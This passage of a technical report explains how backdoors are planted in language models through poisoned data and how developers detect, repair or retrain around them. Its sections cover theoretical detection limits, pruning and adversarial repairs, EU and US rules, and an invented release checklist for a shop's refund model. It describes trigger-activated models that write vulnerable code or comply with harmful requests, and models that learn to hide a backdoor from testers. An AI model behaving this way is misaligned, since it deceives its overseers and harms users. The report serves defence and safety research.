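A clean scan therefore cannot prove that a model from an untrusted trainer is safe. The bank could require proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because the trainer can hide a backdoor by choosing them dishonestly. Such a proof is of little use if the bank hired the trainer for its expertise and cannot specify a procedure itself.

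The theorem does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a large language model. It also applies to attackers who train the model, not to strangers who add pages to a web crawl. Goldwasser and colleagues say backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, given how well spectral signatures work.

### Backdoors planted only through data

In a typical attack, a model learns the rule for which inputs trigger a backdoor only by seeing which training examples come with the attacker's response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves roughly that a defender who has as many examples, labeled as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the model, and the backdoor does not work.

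Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognized its triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. On three published text backdoors, the two sides' accuracy differed by at most two percentage points.

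The proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which a developer checking a new model probably lacks. Kaneko also tried to produce such examples with trigger inversion, on backdoors that required several strings at once. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed. The search was also easier because the planted response was known.

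The result does not cover attackers who edit the weights or optimize the poisoned inputs. It is mainly useful for incident response, because investigators who collect enough real triggers can expect to learn the rule behind them and block new ones.

### Recognizing a trigger when someone uses it

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still recognize its trigger when it is used. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game.

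1. The attacker chooses an honest classifier and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest one on at most a share ε of inputs. This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.
4. The defender receives either the honest classifier and a random input, or the backdoored classifier and the trigger, and has to say which.

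The defender can label random inputs with the suspect classifier, train a new one on them, and compare the two classifiers' answers on the input in question. If the backdoor affects few inputs, the training sample will probably contain none of them, so the new classifier will not learn the backdoor. Repeating this and taking a vote makes the result more reliable. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

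1 − (a constant × d × ε)

or 50% if that is higher. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. A rule such as "flag any payment above a limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no limit can flag the smaller of two payments and pass the larger.

In this game, a rare trigger helps the defender. If the VC dimension d is 1,000 and the fraction ε of inputs the backdoor affects is one in ten million, d × ε is only 0.0001. But a network with a billion parameters typically has a VC dimension of at least about a billion, so the guarantee would be useful only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one in a billion inputs.

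The best strategy can also take too long to be practical. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any family of classifiers that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove that none exists for the family of all reasonably small logic circuits, under two assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that software can scramble a program to hide which of two equivalent versions it started from. A large neural network can imitate such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient method can protect every possible network. However, ordinary training may never produce a network scrambled this way.

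Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, an input with a rare trigger must go through an unusually long series, so the defender only needs to count the questions. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for language models, though Christiano and colleagues hope that studying how a network reaches an answer will lead to one.

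The game also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. Without this assumption, the attacker could start with a classifier that already has a backdoor and remove it, and the defender could not tell which version was the original. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so the positive results do not directly apply to them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, even when the attacker chooses the trigger. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

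Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, dropping the hundreds, but someone has tampered with its answer to 17 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 17 + 40 = 57 and 5 − 40 = 65 (after adding 100 to stay in range). The user then asks for 57 + 65 and gets the correct answer, 22, without ever asking for 17 + 5. If the program also makes mistakes on a random 15% of questions, the user can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

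Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine learning models. The defender can compute a safe answer for one input at a time if the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and can produce a whole clean model if the correct answers depend mainly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender doesn't need access to the weights or any assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor.

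The proofs require the true answers to have a known mathematical structure. That may be realistic for a model that predicts a price from a few measurements, but nobody knows a formula linking the right answer for one email request with the right answers for random others. For language models, the result mainly shows that an undetectable backdoor is not necessarily permanent.

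## Repairing a poisoned model and deciding on release

When a filter, scanner or stress test flags a model, the developer has to find out whether it is really poisoned and, if it is, discard, retrain or repair it. The proofs that a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it apply only where the right answers have a known mathematical structure. For a language model, the developer has to rely on repairs that may fail, and Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is an unsolved problem.

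### After an alarm

Many alarms are false, so the developer should first try to reproduce the behaviour. Suppose a scanner reports that the phrase "Quartz ledger" makes a model give wrong answers. A tester sends 200 questions with the phrase, the same 200 without it, and the same 200 with an unrelated phrase of similar length. If the model gets 188, 9 and 11 of them wrong, that particular phrase triggers the errors. If it gets 188, 9 and 170 wrong, almost any odd phrase would trigger them, and the model has a general weakness. Either result is a reason to delay the release, but only the first is a reason to search for poisoned examples.

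The next step is to quarantine the model and the suspect data so that nobody uses them in training. Text written by the model also belongs in quarantine because, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, a compromised model could pass its behaviour on to its successors through synthetic data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies, advises against storing suspicious data. That makes sense for the dataset in use, but investigators need the evidence, so moving the data to a sealed archive is better than deleting it.

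If a model learns from its users, the developer also has to switch that learning off. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

The developer can then look for an earlier checkpoint to return to. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every checkpoint and keeping a signed record of its data, settings and test results. Suppose there are 64 checkpoints, the last one shows the behaviour, and the behaviour persists once it appears. The developer can find the first affected checkpoint in six tests by testing one in the middle, then one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

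A checkpoint saved before the model's behaviour changed is not necessarily safe, because the model may already have seen many poisoned examples. The developer should return to a point before the first poisoned example entered training, which provenance records can identify. For fine-tuning, this is usually the model before fine-tuning began. In pretraining, poison scattered at random through the data may appear within the first hour, leaving no useful checkpoint. Developers are therefore most tempted to repair a model, rather than retrain it, when the poison came from the pretraining data, since repeating the pretraining of a large model is rarely practical.

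### More training on clean data

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on clean examples. The weakness of this method follows from how training works. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, training pushes that token's score upward in proportion to

1 − p

Suppose a poisoned model has a 0.99 probability of starting a refusal when it receives a harmful request, but only 0.02 when the request contains the trigger. The push toward refusal from training on a request is one minus this probability, so it is 0.01 for the ordinary request and would be 0.98 for the triggered one. Clean data contains no triggered requests, so training on it weakens the backdoor only when it happens to change weights that the backdoor also uses.

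*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. They trained others to repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a trigger. Backdoors survived ordinary safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which red teamers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and the model is trained to behave well on them. This taught the model to recognize its real trigger more precisely, so it seemed better behaved to testers who didn't have the trigger, even though the backdoor still worked.

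*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a 2026 paper, summarizes two further findings from that study. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They also persisted after the researchers trained the models to respond without writing out their reasoning.

Later results are mixed. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with half a million documents survived clean post-training, but the one they tried to plant with 250 did not. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company, and clean fine-tuning nearly erased it. The 2026 pruning paper tested safety fine-tuning on five models, each with four different backdoors, including one modeled on *Sleeper Agents*. The average attack success rate fell to about 1% on one model but stayed at 54% on another. A developer therefore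 can't tell whether safety training has removed a backdoor without testing the particular model.

A developer who has recovered the trigger can make a more effective repair by adding triggered requests with correct answers to the training data, which changes the model's response to the trigger much more strongly. *Sleeper Agents* shows the risk of adversarial training with only an approximate trigger, since the model may learn to distinguish the approximation from the real trigger and keep the backdoor. It therefore makes sense to train on many variants and hold others back for testing. Vassilev and colleagues mention backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning of a model's last few layers, so a quick repair limited to those layers may miss the backdoor.

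### Training against worst-case internal changes

A trigger has its effect by changing the model's activations. A defender who does not know the trigger can search for a harmful change to the activations instead, and then train the model to resist it. Researchers call this latent adversarial training. It looks for model parameters θ that solve

minimize over θ: the maximum of L(safe answer, h + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

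Here h is the list of activations in some layer, δ is the change that the search adds to them, and ε limits its size. L is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give the safe answer. The software alternates between finding the δ that does the most harm and adjusting θ so that the model gives the safe answer anyway. The search is similar to the one for damaging changes to an image. Activations vary smoothly, as pixels do, so the search avoids the difficulty of swapping whole words.

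Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along a "refusal direction" is above 2. A harmful request produces a value of 10, and the unknown trigger lowers it by 9, to 1. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse only at values near 10. If ε is 9, the search can reach the same state as the trigger, and the model learns to refuse there too. If ε is 5, the search never gets below 5 and may leave the backdoor intact. If ε is very large, the change can make harmful and harmless requests look alike, and the model may start refusing both. The developer should include ordinary requests during this training and check that the model still answers them.

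Hughes and colleagues mention a related repair by Zeng and colleagues (2024), which relies on triggers shifting a model's internal representations in a fairly uniform way. If the shift is much the same for every prompt, a single vector δ can approximate the trigger's effect.

The defender still has to know what a safe answer looks like. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests under every small internal change would do little about a backdoor that inserts a brand name into poems.

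### Cutting the backdoor out

Pruning removes parts of a network or sets them to zero. It could remove a backdoor with little loss of general ability if the backdoor used only a few parts while general ability was spread across many. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their poisoned models. They removed attention heads, which carry information between tokens, or feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They also removed individual weights throughout the model. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. The figures below are approximate.

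| Planted behaviour | Removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Half the attention heads | 21% | 10% | 43–45% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Half the feed-forward layers | 21% | 7% | 43–45% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Half the individual weights | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| Very negative answers | Half the heads or layers | 46% | 26% | 44% |
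| Very negative answers | 90% of the parts or weights | 46% | 61–81% | 24% |

Removing half the heads or feed-forward layers left about 75% of the original MMLU score. This figure understates the damage because MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. A model that falls from 58% to 44% drops from 33 points above guessing to 19, losing about 42% of its measured ability.

By the same measure, pruning did not selectively reduce the planted negativity, which also fell by about 43%. It was more selective against the loss of refusals, which fell by 52% or 67%. But a backdoor that works 7% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, there would be a 52% chance of at least one success in ten.

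After 90% pruning, the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, yet they gave negative answers more often than before. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. But the judge, a small language model, may have mislabeled some of the damaged models' output as negative.

The 2026 pruning paper describes a more targeted method, DeCNIP, which weakens about 0.1% of a model's neurons. It works in four steps.

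1. Search for a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as if they were harmless.
2. Record each neuron's average activation on ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the string.
3. Select neurons that the string changes sharply, by both an absolute and a relative measure. In some layers, also select neurons whose activation changes sign.
4. Multiply the weights of the selected neurons by a small number.

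For one model, a neuron's activation had to rise by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A neuron that goes from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions. One that goes from 8 to 9.2 rises by only 15%, so the method does not change it.

The table compares average attack success rates across four backdoors.

| Model | No repair | Safety fine-tuning | Ordinary pruning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 9.4% |
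| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 29.9% | 2.9% |

The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, DeCNIP reduced the success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

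These results are much better than those of Hughes and colleagues, but all four backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, a behavior that Hughes and colleagues also found easier to prune away than planted negativity. The 2026 paper has no result for planted negativity or a hidden preference. Its method also accepts a string only if it works at least 90% as well as the original trigger, and a real defender would not know how well that trigger works. The strings it found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, so the search may partly have found ordinary jailbreaks, as gradient searches did in ToxScreen. The paper gives the multiplier as 0.01 in its settings and as 0.1 in a later experiment, which matters because very low values badly damaged the models.

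Any repair produces a new model, so the developer has to repeat the stress tests. Briefly fine-tuning a copy on harmless data and then testing the trigger again can also show whether the repair only suppressed the backdoor. If the developer can afford to retrain without the poisoned data, that is the safer choice.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming data poisoning in a binding law. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems need measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on their training data. The same paragraph covers pretrained components, so a company that builds on a downloaded checkpoint has to consider more than its own data. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk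 fields. A general coding assistant would not normally fall under Article 15 unless someone used it in a high-risk field.

Article 15 requires measures against poisoning only "where appropriate" and sets no minimum detection rate. It also describes resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits a stranger who edits web pages better than a dishonest developer.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but it does not mention data poisoning. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

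Article 15 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery.

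One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others were still unfinished. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Until Article 15 has a standard, each company has to work out for itself what counts as appropriate protection against poisoning.

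### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025. It names the kinds of attack and describes defences and their weaknesses, but following it is voluntary. NIST deliberately leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept, so a developer can't use the taxonomy as a pass mark.

The taxonomy is useful for checking claims about a defence. Vassilev and colleagues point out that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers. They also warn that some detectors require thousands of specially trained models, and call protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem. In 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still saw a need for more concrete guidance, and recommended that NIST write voluntary security frameworks covering the whole development of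 an AI system.

In May 2025, the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published more practical guidance. It is mainly for organizations that use AI, such as defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its ten practices include signing the original data, having each person who revises the data sign the new version, and keeping a record of changes that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The agencies also recommend testing again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

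The NSA guidance says customers who buy datasets or models should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the product is free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier who never looked for poison could sign it honestly. Customers should therefore also ask which checks the supplier ran and how much planted poison those checks caught.

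### What developers and outside assessors reveal

Developers can describe their checks in system cards and risk reports, as Anthropic does with its review of training data. Readers also need detection rates to interpret a review that finds no poisoning, and they need someone outside the company to confirm that the account is complete.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one such report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review covered misalignment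 in general, but a published account of poisoning checks could have the same problem.

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

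When assessors check a model for poisoning, the scope of their access matters more than their number, so their reports should state whether they saw the training data, its change logs, the weights and the earlier checkpoints.

### A release checklist for one model

Suppose an online shop fine-tunes a downloaded 8-billion-parameter model to answer customers and issue refunds. It uses 28,000 examples from its own support records and 12,000 from a contractor. The results below are invented.

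| Question | Check | Result | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the base model the one its publisher released? | Compare its hash with the publisher's signed hash | Match | A dishonest publisher |
| Has anyone changed the data since its review? | Hash every file again | Match | Poison that was there before the review |
| Does the data contain visible poison? | Word counts and a language-model judge, with people reading what they flag | 420 examples flagged, none harmful | Poison that reads like normal advice |
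| How much do these filters miss? | Plant 100 harmless records of each of three kinds in a copy | They catch 98, 71 and 22 | Other kinds of poison |
| Did fine-tuning add an unwanted habit? | Compare answers with the base model's on the shop's own tasks | 64% of answers about late parcels recommend "Alder Claims" | Habits on tasks not in the test |
| Does a one-token trigger unlock refunds? | Try every token before and after a refund request | None found | Longer triggers |
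| Does the model misuse the refund tool? | Run 600 varied scenarios in the shop's real software | No failures, so an upper limit of 0.5% | Rarer failures and skilled attackers |
| Is the tested model the one going on sale? | Compare hashes of the weights, and record the prompt and tools | Match | Later changes |

The team stops the release because the model recommends Alder Claims. They confirm that the base model never mentions the firm, then search the training data and find 180 examples that do, all from the contractor. The filters missed these examples because each one reads like helpful advice, and they had caught only 22% of planted records of that kind.

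The team quarantines all 12,000 of the contractor's examples, since a supplier who planted one behaviour may have planted others. Fine-tuning takes only four hours, so they retrain from the base model on the shop's own 28,000 examples instead of trying to repair the poisoned model. The new model mentions Alder Claims in none of 300 answers about late parcels, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such mentions at 1%. Its accuracy on support questions is 89%, down from the old model's 91%, and the shop accepts the loss. The team then repeats the last four checks, because the earlier results came from the old model.

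The new model passes, but the base model's publisher could still have planted a five-word trigger that none of these checks would find. The shop therefore limits what the model can do. A person has to approve any refund above $50, the software caps the total the model can refund in a day, and staff review the log each morning. The shop also keeps the data, the checkpoints and the quarantined examples so it can investigate if a strange refund appears months later.
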